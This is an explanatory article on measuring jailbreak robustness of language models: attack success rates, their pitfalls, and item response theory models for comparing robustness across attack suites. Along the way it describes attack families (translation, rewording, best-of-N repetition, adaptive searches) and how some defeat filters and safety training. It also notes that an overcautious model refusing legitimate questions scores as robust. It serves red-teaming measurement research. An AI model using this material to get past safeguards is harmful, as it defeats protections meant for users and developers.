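# Measuring jailbreak difficulty and model robustness on a common scale

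## Jailbreaks, attack success rates and when they can be compared

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help setting up a phishing website. Jailbreaks have been a problem for chatbots almost since their release, so developers, academics and government institutes attack models on purpose, which is called red teaming. Some red teaming is only meant to find weaknesses, but testers increasingly also want to quantify their results, and they use the numbers to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one.

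The usual measure of a model's robustness to jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks in a test that a judge scores as successful. It depends on the attacks, the number of tries and how success is judged as well as on the model, and changing any of these can raise or lower it substantially.

### The parts of a jailbreak test

A test starts from a list of harmful goals, which are requests the model should refuse. An attack method turns each goal into a prompt. Some methods reword or translate the request or set it inside a story, others use a second model to search for wording that works, and a few repeat the request unchanged. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the response is safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, but in large tests it is usually a rule or another language model. The test evaluates a model configuration, which is the model together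 with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its filters and its sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical benchmark of this kind, with 342 harmful requests in 12 risk categories, 19 attack methods and 14 models. It counts an attack as successful only if the response both violates the safety policy and answers the harmful request. Not every tester requires both, and this can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language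 model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first of the eight under one judge and last under the other. The researchers also read one model's 50 final responses to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

### How the rate moves when the model does not

If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Testers can report either figure as the attack success rate for the same attack on the same model, depending on whether they count successes per attempt or count a goal as achieved when any of ten attempts works. In general, an attack with chance p per attempt succeeds at least once in K independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

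This formula holds for a single goal with its own p, but not for an average over many goals, because goals differ. Suppose attempts succeed 20% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half. The average is still 10%, but ten attempts now achieve only about 45% of the goals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore fitted a distribution of success chances across goals. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The simple formula, applied to each goal's observed rate, was off by 12 points, in part because it treats a goal with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

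Extra attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against the model GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack with the lower single-attempt rate had overtaken its rival by 15 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on one of their models, where a rewording attack beat a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32%. They then allowed each at most five responses per goal, and the rewording attack lost by 16% to 66%. (The new rules also left it with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole swing.)

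Companies face the same choice when they report on their own models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts and in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The figures for Claude Opus 5 with thinking enabled were 2.68% and 27 of 40. Fable 5.1 therefore looks more than three times as vulnerable when counted by attempts, but only slightly more vulnerable when counted by scenarios. Success rates varied between scenarios here too. If every scenario had carried a 9.26% risk on each independent attempt, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40.

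Many attacks also have settings of their own. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack against Mistral-7B on 100 goals, using three published templates at three depths each. The success rate averaged 39.7% over the nine combinations and reached 69% for the best one, while at the greatest depth at least one of the three templates worked on 88% of the goals. Someone summarising this experiment could reasonably report any of these three figures. A stricter criterion for success can also lower the rate. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that it fell by 12 to 24 points when ten evaluations in a row, instead of one, had to return a harmful verdict.

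Attack success rates also depend on the choice of attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by researchers at AI4I, found confirmed jailbreak rates of 0.2% or less for fixed templates. Nearly all the successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's refusals.

### What an attack success rate estimates

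*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when two attack success rates can be compared, starting with an example from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% under standard care. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is generalising from the patients in the trial to a wider population, and is also assuming that three-year survival is a sensible measure of how well a treatment works. If the researchers had measured survival at two years in one group and three years in the other, the results would not support that conclusion, however many patients took part.

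On their account an attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and what it estimates is a probability in a population of possible attacks. A threat model fixes that population. It has three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles for any response whether it really is undesirable;
- a distribution of harmful goals, from which the goals in the test are a sample;
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources, knowledge and access to the model.

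The tester must also choose an aggregation rule, which turns the results of many attempts into one verdict per goal. A one-shot rule measures the probability that a single response to a randomly drawn goal meets the criterion, while a best-of-K rule measures the probability that at least one of K responses does. These are different quantities even when the model, goals and judge are the same.

A comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the population quantities the rates estimate be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which requires that each rate be a sound measurement of its own quantity. Increasing the sample size does not help meet either condition.

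The main example of an incoherent comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who proposed attacking models by varying only their decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word). On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that optimises a string of added text. But GCG got one response per goal, while the new method got 392 (eight samples from each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. An attack that succeeds in only 1% of responses to a goal has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the two reported rates do not show which attack is better.

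Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the decoding settings mattered in their own right. They used the same 100 goals and collected 49 responses per goal under every setting, adding two temperatures higher than any in the original study. On the 13B model the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of goals with at least one success in 49, however, climbed as the temperature rose. The reason lies in the spread between goals. At higher temperatures many goals became less likely to succeed, while others moved from practically zero to slightly above it. The average hardly changed, but a small chance taken 49 times is no longer small. (The 7B version of the model did show a clearer rise in the one-shot rate, so the flat line is not a general law.)

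Elaborate attacks may not beat simply repeating the request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per goal but allowing the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best method in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but the original gap between the methods and the baseline came largely from the extra tries. Nguyen and colleagues later found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. Their unmodified requests never succeeded against Llama 2 on a single try. Over 100 tries, half of them succeeded at least once according to the stricter judge, and 42% according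 to an informal reading by hand.

### When the test measures something else

Even when the attempts are matched, success rates can be misleading if the goals or the verdicts are wrong. The 160 "harmful" requests in the comparison by Chu and colleagues include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in the comparison's political category and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign of weakness, but answering a harmless question is not a failure.

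Judges add their own errors, which can differ from model to model. In one worked example, this leads two equally vulnerable systems to score 0.46 and 0.60. People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded even when nobody has misread the output. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only public information that gave no meaningful help in causing harm. A test that treats any compliance as a successful attack would count outputs of the second kind, while a test that counts only answers that add to real danger would not.

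Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had earlier listed what can go wrong throughout an evaluation, from dataset to verdict. One problem is sampling noise. Common datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so many published differences between models could be due to chance.

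A larger sample would not fix the other problems on their list. With one well-known attack on one model, reasonable choices of chat template, numerical precision and text filtering gave success rates from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system prompt gave 47%. Many automated attacks steer the model towards a fixed opening phrase, so a model that would naturally agree in other words looks more robust than it is. Deployed chatbots sample their words, but testers often have the model pick the most probable word every time, which tends to make it look safer. Attacks also run with unequal budgets, and those that make many tries give the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

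The same paper also argues against worrying too much. Small datasets make research cheap and fast, and 50 requests were enough to show that attacks tailored to a model can reach very high success rates. Image generation advanced quickly even though many researchers distrusted its metrics. This is a fair defence of tests of whether an attack works at all. It is a much weaker defence of a claim that one model resists attacks better than another when their attack success rates are ten points apart and came from different suites.

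In an appendix, Chouldechova and colleagues describe another mismatch, which arises when testers compare a model's rates across risk areas and conclude that it is weaker in one than in another, without checking that the prompts are equally hard. The test may amount to a novice exam in one area and a graduate exam in the other. Item response theory, the statistics behind large educational tests, deals with this problem by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. Its most obvious use here is to account for attacks of unequal strength. It might also account for unequal numbers of attempts, provided that testers kept the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found the logs from earlier studies too coarse for their purpose and had to run new experiments. It is harder to see how statistics could correct for a list of harmless goals, or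 a judge that labels a translation as harmful, because a model fitted to those verdicts would reproduce their errors.

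## One equation for robustness and attack difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) explains each response in a test by a property of the respondent and properties of the item. In an exam, pupils answer questions. In a jailbreak test, model configurations respond to attacks, and a safe response takes the place of a correct answer. The simplest equation of this kind is the Rasch model, which the statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

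P(resist) = σ(θ − b)

P(resist) is the probability that the judge scores the response as safe, θ (theta) is the model's robustness, and b is the attack's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. P(resist) depends only on the difference between θ and b. The model resists half the time when they are equal, 73% of the time when θ is one unit higher than b, and 27% of the time when θ is one unit lower.

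The odds of resisting are the chance of resisting divided by the chance of failing, and their logarithm is θ − b. The unit of this scale is the logit, and each extra logit of robustness multiplies the odds of resisting by e, or about 2.7.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each attack a second number, its discrimination a:

P(resist) = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, is positive and sets how sharply the chance of resisting rises with robustness. A model one unit above an attack's difficulty resists it 88% of the time if a = 2 and 62% if a = 0.5. An attack with a low a works almost as well on robust models as on weak ones, so its results do little to distinguish them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter in an online textbook on measuring AI systems, applies the 2PL to attacks in this form and calls b the attack's strength.

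In these equations b is difficulty for the model, so a high b means a strong attack. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses "difficulty" in the same sense, where even fairly safe models tend to respond unsafely to an item with a high b. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) instead measures difficulty for the attacker. Its "jailbreak difficulty" is the number of attempts needed to break a request, so a high value marks a request that the model resists well. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter switches to the attacker's convention in a later passage, where θ is the model's vulnerability, b is the prompt's difficulty for the attacker, and the same formula gives the chance that the attack succeeds. The two conventions carry the same information with the signs reversed, so the "most difficult" items are the strongest attacks under the first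 and the weakest under the second.

### Two models that faced different attacks

Suppose model A has a robustness of 1 and model B has a robustness of 0. The Rasch model gives these chances of resisting four attacks:

| Attack difficulty (b) | Model A (θ = 1) | Model B (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% |
| −1 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% |

Suppose a tester runs only the two strong attacks on A and only the two weak ones on B. About 62% of the attacks on A succeed, compared with about 19% of those on B. These rates make B look much safer, although A is more likely than B to resist each attack in the table. If both models had faced all four attacks, the rates would have been 35% for A and 50% for B.

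Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out that a benchmark score averages a model's performance over the mix of difficulties in the benchmark. They focus mainly on two models that take the same test. Changing the mix can widen or narrow the gap between those models, and can reverse it if the weaker model does better at some difficulties. Under the Rasch model, the gap in expected scores cannot reverse when both models face the same attacks, so the reversal in the example comes entirely from giving them different attacks.

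*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) attributes similar errors in other fields to the use of simple averages when data are sparse and items differ in difficulty. IRT recovered the true order of item difficulty in all four domains the paper studied, including clinical trials and self-driving cars. These results are encouraging for IRT, but they do not show whether jailbreaks follow the equation.

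The example also assumes the four difficulties are known. The two success rates alone don't show whether A is weak or its attacks were strong. The difficulties have to come from calibration, which means running the attacks against a reference panel of other models and using a statistical fit to estimate b for each attack.

### Why the attacks cancel out

Take any attack with difficulty b. The log-odds that A resists it are θ_A − b, and the log-odds for B are θ_B − b. Subtracting one from the other gives

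(θ_A − b) − (θ_B − b) = θ_A − θ_B

The attack's difficulty has disappeared, so the difference between the two models in log-odds is the same on every attack. The same step works for two attacks on one model:

(θ − b_1) − (θ − b_2) = b_2 − b_1

Here the model's robustness cancels out, so the difference between two attacks is the same for every model. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, it lets testers compare models across different sets of items, provided that the Rasch model fits the data.

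In the example, A's odds of resisting the attack with b = 1 are 1 to 1, and B's are about 0.37 to 1. On the attack with b = −2, their odds are 20 to 1 and 7.4 to 1. A's odds are 2.7 times B's on both attacks, but A leads by 23 percentage points on the first and only 7 on the second. A gap between two models' attack success rates on one suite therefore does not carry over to another, even if both models face the same attacks in each suite.

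In the Rasch model, the estimate of θ depends only on how many attacks in a given suite a model resisted, a property that goes together with specific objectivity. It follows from writing the probability of a whole pattern of safe and unsafe responses as the product of the probabilities of the single responses. Two models that resist 60 of the same 100 attacks get the same score, even if they resisted different ones. Rasch scores thus rank models exactly as attack success rates do when all the models have faced the same complete suite. The rankings can differ only when the suites differ or some responses are missing.

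Stanford AIMS Lab also gives the converse. Among equations in which the chance of success depends only on θ − b, the Rasch model is the only one for which the plain count contains all the information about θ. The chapter concludes that reporting an average score is justified only if this property holds. This is slightly too strong, because Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability in a population of attacks, which doesn't require θ. The conclusion does apply to anyone who uses the rate to measure a general robustness that would carry over to other attacks.

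### What the 2PL gives up and what it keeps

In the 2PL the log-odds of resisting are a(θ − b), so the difference between A and B on one attack is

a(θ_A − b) − a(θ_B − b) = a(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty still cancels, but the logit gap between the models now depends on the attack's discrimination, a. A one-unit difference in robustness produces a gap of two logits on an attack with a = 2 and half a logit on an attack with a = 0.5.

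For two attacks on one model, the difference in log-odds is (a_1 − a_2)θ − a_1b_1 + a_2b_2. If the attacks have different discriminations, θ remains in the expression, so which attack is stronger can depend on the model. Suppose both attacks have b = 0, but the first has a = 2 and the second has a = 0.5. A model with θ = 1 resists the first attack 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time. A model with θ = −1 resists them 12% and 38% of the time. The second attack is therefore stronger against the robust model but weaker against the fragile one.

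The number of attacks a model resists is also no longer enough to determine its score, because the 2PL weights each resisted attack by its discrimination. A model that resists only the first of these two attacks gets a higher score than a model that resists only the second. *Position* (2025) warns that this can mislead readers who think of ability as accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

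The 2PL still has some invariance. Because every a is positive, the more robust of two models is more likely to resist any given attack. Ratios of gaps between models are also the same on every attack, because a cancels. If A and B are twice as far apart in θ as C and D, their log-odds of resisting any attack are also twice as far apart. Most importantly, the 2PL keeps parameter invariance. If the equation is correct, an attack has the same a and b whichever models the tester uses for calibration, and a model has the same θ whichever attacks it faces, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

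The comparison of A and B in the example therefore does not depend on choosing the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, where they fit the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks. They point out that their scores, unlike raw pass rates, stay on a common scale when models answer different subsets of the items. But parameter invariance applies to the true values when the equation is correct. The estimates still vary with sampling error, and a wrong equation can shift them systematically.

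### The zero and the unit

If a tester adds 5 to every θ and every b in a Rasch model, the differences between them don't change, and neither do the predicted probabilities. Data therefore can't determine where zero belongs, so the tester has to choose. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) calibrated their items on a panel of nine open-weight models and required the models' robustness scores to sum to zero, so zero is the panel's average robustness.

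Zero on the robustness scale is the average score of the models in the panel, so changing the panel moves it. In one of Wang and colleagues' fits for harmful requests, the most robust of the nine models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 1.41 logits, and the other eight averaged about −0.18. If Qwen3-30B-A3B were removed, resetting the average to zero would raise every remaining score by about 0.18 logits, even if nothing else in the fit changed and no model had improved. Wang and colleagues therefore shifted their scales to align them before comparing fits with different panels.

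The 2PL also leaves the unit open, because doubling every θ and b and halving every a gives the same probabilities. Testers usually settle this by assuming that robustness in the panel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. One unit is then roughly the standard deviation of robustness among the panel's models, so it is a larger step in a varied panel than in a uniform one.

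The Rasch model fixes its unit by setting every attack's discrimination to 1. This works within a suite but can hide differences in discrimination between suites. If every attack in one suite discriminates twice as sharply as every attack in another, the same two models will be twice as far apart in logits on the first suite.

Two laboratories could thus each report a robustness of 0.8 for models that are not equally robust. To put their results on one scale, they need some attacks or models in common, so that they can estimate the shift between their scales and, for the 2PL, the change of unit. Even on a shared scale, the zero is set by convention, so a model with θ = 2 is not "twice as robust" as one with θ = 1.

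### What a comparison across suites assumes

Suppose a laboratory calibrates a bank of attacks, tests A on some of them and B on others, and concludes that A is more robust because its θ is higher. This conclusion rests on five premises:

1. **Stable items.** Each attack has the same difficulty and discrimination in the new test as it had in calibration. The prompt, the settings and the judge have not changed, and developers have not trained their models against that particular attack.
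2. **Adequate estimation.** The errors in a, b and θ are small compared with the difference between A and B.
3. **One trait.** A single number per model is enough to account for its resistance to all the attacks.
4. **A sound link.** The attacks that A faced and the attacks that B faced have parameters on the same scale.
5. **Items that work alike for all models.** Any two models with the same θ have the same chance of resisting a given attack.

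If all five premises hold, the difference in θ reflects the models and not the choice of attacks. The equations don't guarantee the premises, which partly overlap. If one developer's models are unusually good at resisting translated requests, a single translated request in the suite violates the fifth premise, but fifty of them might be better described as measuring a second trait, which violates the third.

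Meeting all five would still leave open what θ measures. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a model that refuses anything sensitive, including legitimate questions, will score well on a test that only counts refusals. The equations would give that model a high robustness score, and the score might still be comparable across suites.

### The dispute over Rasch and the 2PL

Researchers who apply IRT to safety tests disagree about which equation to use, a dispute that is older than language models. One school of measurement treats the Rasch model as a standard that data must meet. *Objectivity*, a chapter from this school, requires measures that people can use "without qualification as to which was the particular instrument". The other school treats an equation as a description of the data and judges it by how well it fits.

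Stanford AIMS Lab presents arguments for both the Rasch model and the 2PL. The argument for the Rasch model is that only its structure gives every item the same unit, while the 2PL gets its unit from a convention. Defenders of the 2PL reply that a conventional unit is good enough for ranking models, and that discarding items until the rest discriminate equally loses real information about which items separate the models.

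In safety work, Wang and colleagues chose the Rasch model for Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that keeps adding new items to an existing scale, because specific objectivity is weaker in the alternatives. They also tested how well each equation predicts unseen results. They collected 40 responses to each item from each of nine models, hid a random tenth of the model–item pairs, fitted the equations to the rest and predicted the hidden pairs. In all four of their categories, the 2PL fitted the visible pairs better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but predicted the hidden ones worse. Each discrimination was estimated from at most nine success rates, and the 2PL seems to have fitted quirks that did not generalise.

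The advantage was smallest for harmful requests, the category that contains the jailbreaks. For these requests, the prediction error (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) on a single random split was 7,231 for the Rasch model, 7,284 for the 2PL, and 6,843 for a three-parameter model. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, so that P(resist) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), and even the least robust model resists an attack with probability at least c.

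Spagliardi et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both chose the 2PL because safety items differ too much in discrimination to share a single value. Fonseca Rivera et al. fitted it to responses from up to 192 models and found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance, rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks.

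Both groups also wanted to build short tests, for which an item's discrimination, a, is useful. The information an item gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of resisting. For a model whose robustness equals the item's difficulty, one item with a = 2 gives as much information as 16 items with a = 0.5. The Rasch model can't capture this difference because it assigns every item the same discrimination.

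The evidence from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is more mixed than those tests suggest. They also compared the equations using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that reward fit and penalize each added parameter. The 2PL scored better on AIC for all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model scored better on BIC for seven. With 170 models, the BIC penalty is about five points per parameter, compared with two for AIC, and the 2PL adds between 200 and 1,300 parameters. The researchers set the BIC result aside, partly because the Rasch model assumes equal discriminations and the fitted values varied widely.

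But noise produces some of that spread. They split the models into two halves and fitted each separately. On the benchmark AdvBench, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half, and on HarmBench they kept 38%. Adding statistical priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%, and the main results use the fits with priors. But some of this improvement is automatic, because a prior strong enough to make all discriminations equal would raise both percentages to 100%.

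The number of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues found that BIC favoured the Rasch model on 21 of 25 capability benchmarks, most of which they had calibrated with only 12 models. The discriminations may well differ, but there is little hope of estimating them with so few models, whereas it is reasonable to try with 150 or more. The likelihood-ratio tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are strong evidence that the discriminations differ, but they compared the Rasch model and the 2PL only on the data used to fit them. A test on hidden responses, like the one by Wang and colleagues, would show whether the extra parameters help with 150 or more models.

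The two studies have similar results for harmful requests. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which adding a floor improved AIC. Harmful requests were also the only category in which Wang and colleagues found that the three-parameter model predicted hidden results better than the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient judging of some items could create such a floor. Another possible cause is that weak models cannot follow an elaborate attack and so give harmless answers by accident, which would make them look more robust to sophisticated attacks than either the Rasch model or the 2PL predicts.

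None of the three equations predicted individual results closely. On the hidden harmful-request pairs, each equation's predicted chance of resisting was typically off by about 25 percentage points, while sampling error over 40 responses is at most about 8 points. Imprecise parameter estimates explain some of the remaining error. Some may also come from particular attacks working unusually well or badly on particular models, which neither a common discrimination nor a separate one for each item can capture.

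Testers can check this more directly than educators can, because a model can respond to the same attack 40 times with no memory of earlier attempts, while a pupil would remember the question. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that testers can use repeated sampling to estimate each model's chance of resisting each attack without assuming any equation, and then check whether the pattern holds. If model A leads model B by one logit on some attacks and by three on others, and sampling error can't account for the difference, the Rasch model is wrong for those attacks. If B leads on some of them, the 2PL is wrong too.

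When all the models have faced the same attacks, the choice of equation may not affect their ranking much. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between 2PL scores and the plain share of safe responses on each of their six benchmarks, and Rasch scores would rank the models exactly as that share does. The choice may matter more when the models have faced different attacks. If the attacks on one model discriminate more sharply than those on another, a Rasch fit can misstate the distance between the two models. A 2PL fit can correct for this, but only as well as it has estimated the discriminations.

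## What counts as one attack and one model

Every pupil in an exam reads the same question, so it makes sense to give the question its own difficulty. Some jailbreak attackers also send the same text to every model, but others often write a new prompt for each model and revise it after every refusal. When they do, it is unclear what the difficulty b would describe.

An attack item is one fixed attack prompt, together with its harmful goal, its settings (such as the number of attempts) and the judge that scores the result as safe or unsafe. Changing any of these produces a new item, which may have a different b. This strict definition excludes many of the strongest attacks in the form attackers use.

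### Fixed prompts, fixed methods and adaptive attackers

A fixed prompt is the attack most like an exam question, because every model can receive the same text. It could therefore have a single difficulty, b, for all models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested whether it does in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They took small models trained on 25 datasets, with three separate training runs per dataset, and made two safety-trained versions of each, changing only the order of the safety training examples. They then sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 models.

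Two models from the same original training run had nearly identical weaknesses. Their attack success rates, compared prompt by prompt and corrected for sampling noise, had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and to 0.779 for runs on different data. Differences in overall robustness can't explain the drop, because twelve models trained on one of the datasets all had average success rates between 46% and 51%, yet those from separate runs still correlated at only about 0.81. Any equation with a single θ per model predicts almost the same result on each prompt for equally robust models, so it can't capture these differences.

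Much of the difficulty carried over. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run. Rankings of attacks carried over less well. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in only 27% of pairs of models from separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety training. The models had at most a billion parameters. The automated judge missed many refusals, but hand labels on four of the models showed a similar pattern.

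Some methods write a new prompt for each goal, for example by asking a second model to reword the request. If the tester runs the method once and saves the prompts, they become ordinary fixed items. If the tester reruns the method for every model, each model gets different prompts, and b describes the method's typical strength on that goal. b is still a property of the attack, provided the method never uses the target model to write the prompts. The variation between runs flattens the curve, so such an item separates models less sharply than a single saved prompt would.

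When an attacker adapts its prompts to the model's replies, two models face different prompts, so the measured difficulty is a property of the attack and model together. Even for the same attack and model, it may vary between runs. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same adaptive search three times against Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training, using the same 100 goals. The search achieved about 74 goals per run, and the average correlation between the outcomes of two runs was 0.62. Together, these figures imply that about 15 of the 100 goals switch between success and failure from one run to the next.

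On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, the average correlation between runs was only 0.30. A run achieved about 15 goals, so at that correlation a second run would repeat only about six of them. The judge caused little of this variation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had it grade the same Vicuna responses twice, its verdicts correlated at 0.93.

Item response theory can accommodate this randomness because it expects chance in every response. A tester could treat the whole search program, including its goal and budget, as the item and count its luck as part of the response. The program would then have its own b only if its advantage over other attacks held from one model to the next. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success drops sharply once the target is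 more capable than the attacker. That pattern is compatible with a fixed b for each attacker, because greater capability may simply raise the target's θ.

Inferring resistance to adaptive attackers from results on fixed prompts is riskier. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had put the failure rates near zero. Researchers can save the final prompts of an adaptive attack as fixed items, but those prompts are tuned to one model and may work much less well on others.

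### Adding up goal, method and judge

Many attack items combine a goal with a method. The linear logistic test model, an extension of the Rasch model, estimates a difficulty for each component and adds them:

b = g + m

Here g is higher for goals that models refuse less readily, and m is higher for stronger methods. The log-odds of resisting are then θ − g − m. A suite that crosses 100 goals with 20 methods has 2,000 items, but this equation describes their difficulties with 119 free numbers (100 for goals plus 20 for methods, minus one that only sets the zero). It also predicts the difficulty of combinations that nobody has run. Wang and colleagues similarly build items by adding difficulty-raising techniques to a bare request, but they estimate a separate b for each finished item.

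Good evidence supports the goal term. When an attacker sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works, the requests that take longest on one model also tend to take longest on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted an additive equation with one term for each safeguard around the model and one for each goal. On Vicuna, the goal terms had a standard deviation of 2.73 logits and accounted for 69% of the variance on the logit scale. If a model resists an average goal half the time, it resists a goal one standard deviation harder for the attacker about 94% of the time. On Llama-2, the goal terms accounted for about 50% of the variance, so how much the goal matters depends on the model.

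The equation can include a third term, s, for the judge's severity, or how readily it calls a response unsafe. It then becomes b = g + m + s. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of equation, a many-facet Rasch model, for ratings of summaries, subtracting the rater's severity from the summary's quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, 12 model judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and all five version changes it tested shifted a judge's severity. An item's definition therefore has to include the judge's version as well as its name.

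The definition should also say how to count responses that the judge refuses to grade. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a safety-trained model as the judge, and it refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge found 167 of these harmful. Counting the refusals as safe would have lowered the attack success rates by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences.

### What would refute the sum

Testers can check the additive equation. If one method is two logits stronger than another on fraud requests, it must also be two logits stronger on weapons requests. If it isn't, goal and method interact and the equation is wrong. The Rasch model still works in that case, because the tester can give each combination of goal and method its own difficulty b. An interaction with the model under attack is more serious, because no single b for a combination will then fit every model.

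Chang and colleagues found signs of such an interaction. They used 1,212 prompts that each put one of 300 requests into one of 91 templates. For every model separately, they estimated the effects of templates and requests and subtracted both. What remained was much more alike in models from the same training run than in models from separate runs. The gap between the two correlations was 0.525, compared with 0.210 before the subtraction. So particular combinations work unusually well or badly on particular models, even after allowing each model its own template effects. (The fit used success rates instead of log-odds. This can create leftovers even when the sum is right, but they should look much the same in equally robust models.)

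The difference in severity between two judges can also vary by attack method. For example, the translation attack ranked first of eight under one judge and last under another, whereas a constant difference in severity would have moved all eight attacks in the same direction.

Safeguards give even clearer cases. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter cut the success rate from 32% to zero for an attack that appends a fixed string, but only from 74% to 72% for a search that uses fluent sentences. The additive equation cannot fit both results because it represents the filter as the same increase in θ for both attacks.

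Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Within ten steps, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 36% of goals against the original and 67% against the safety-trained version. An attack that rewrites its prompts in response to refusals succeeded on 98% and 75%, respectively. The extra training made the model weaker against the first attack and stronger against the second. Under the Rasch model, average success rates over the same goals can't reverse like this, whatever the difficulties.

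### How much another attempt adds

The number of attempts is part of the item, and for independent attempts its effect has an exact form. Let q be the chance that the model resists one attempt. It resists all K attempts with probability q^K. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

−log P(resist all K) = K × (−log q)

and taking the logarithm again gives

log(−log P(resist all K)) = log K + log(−log q)

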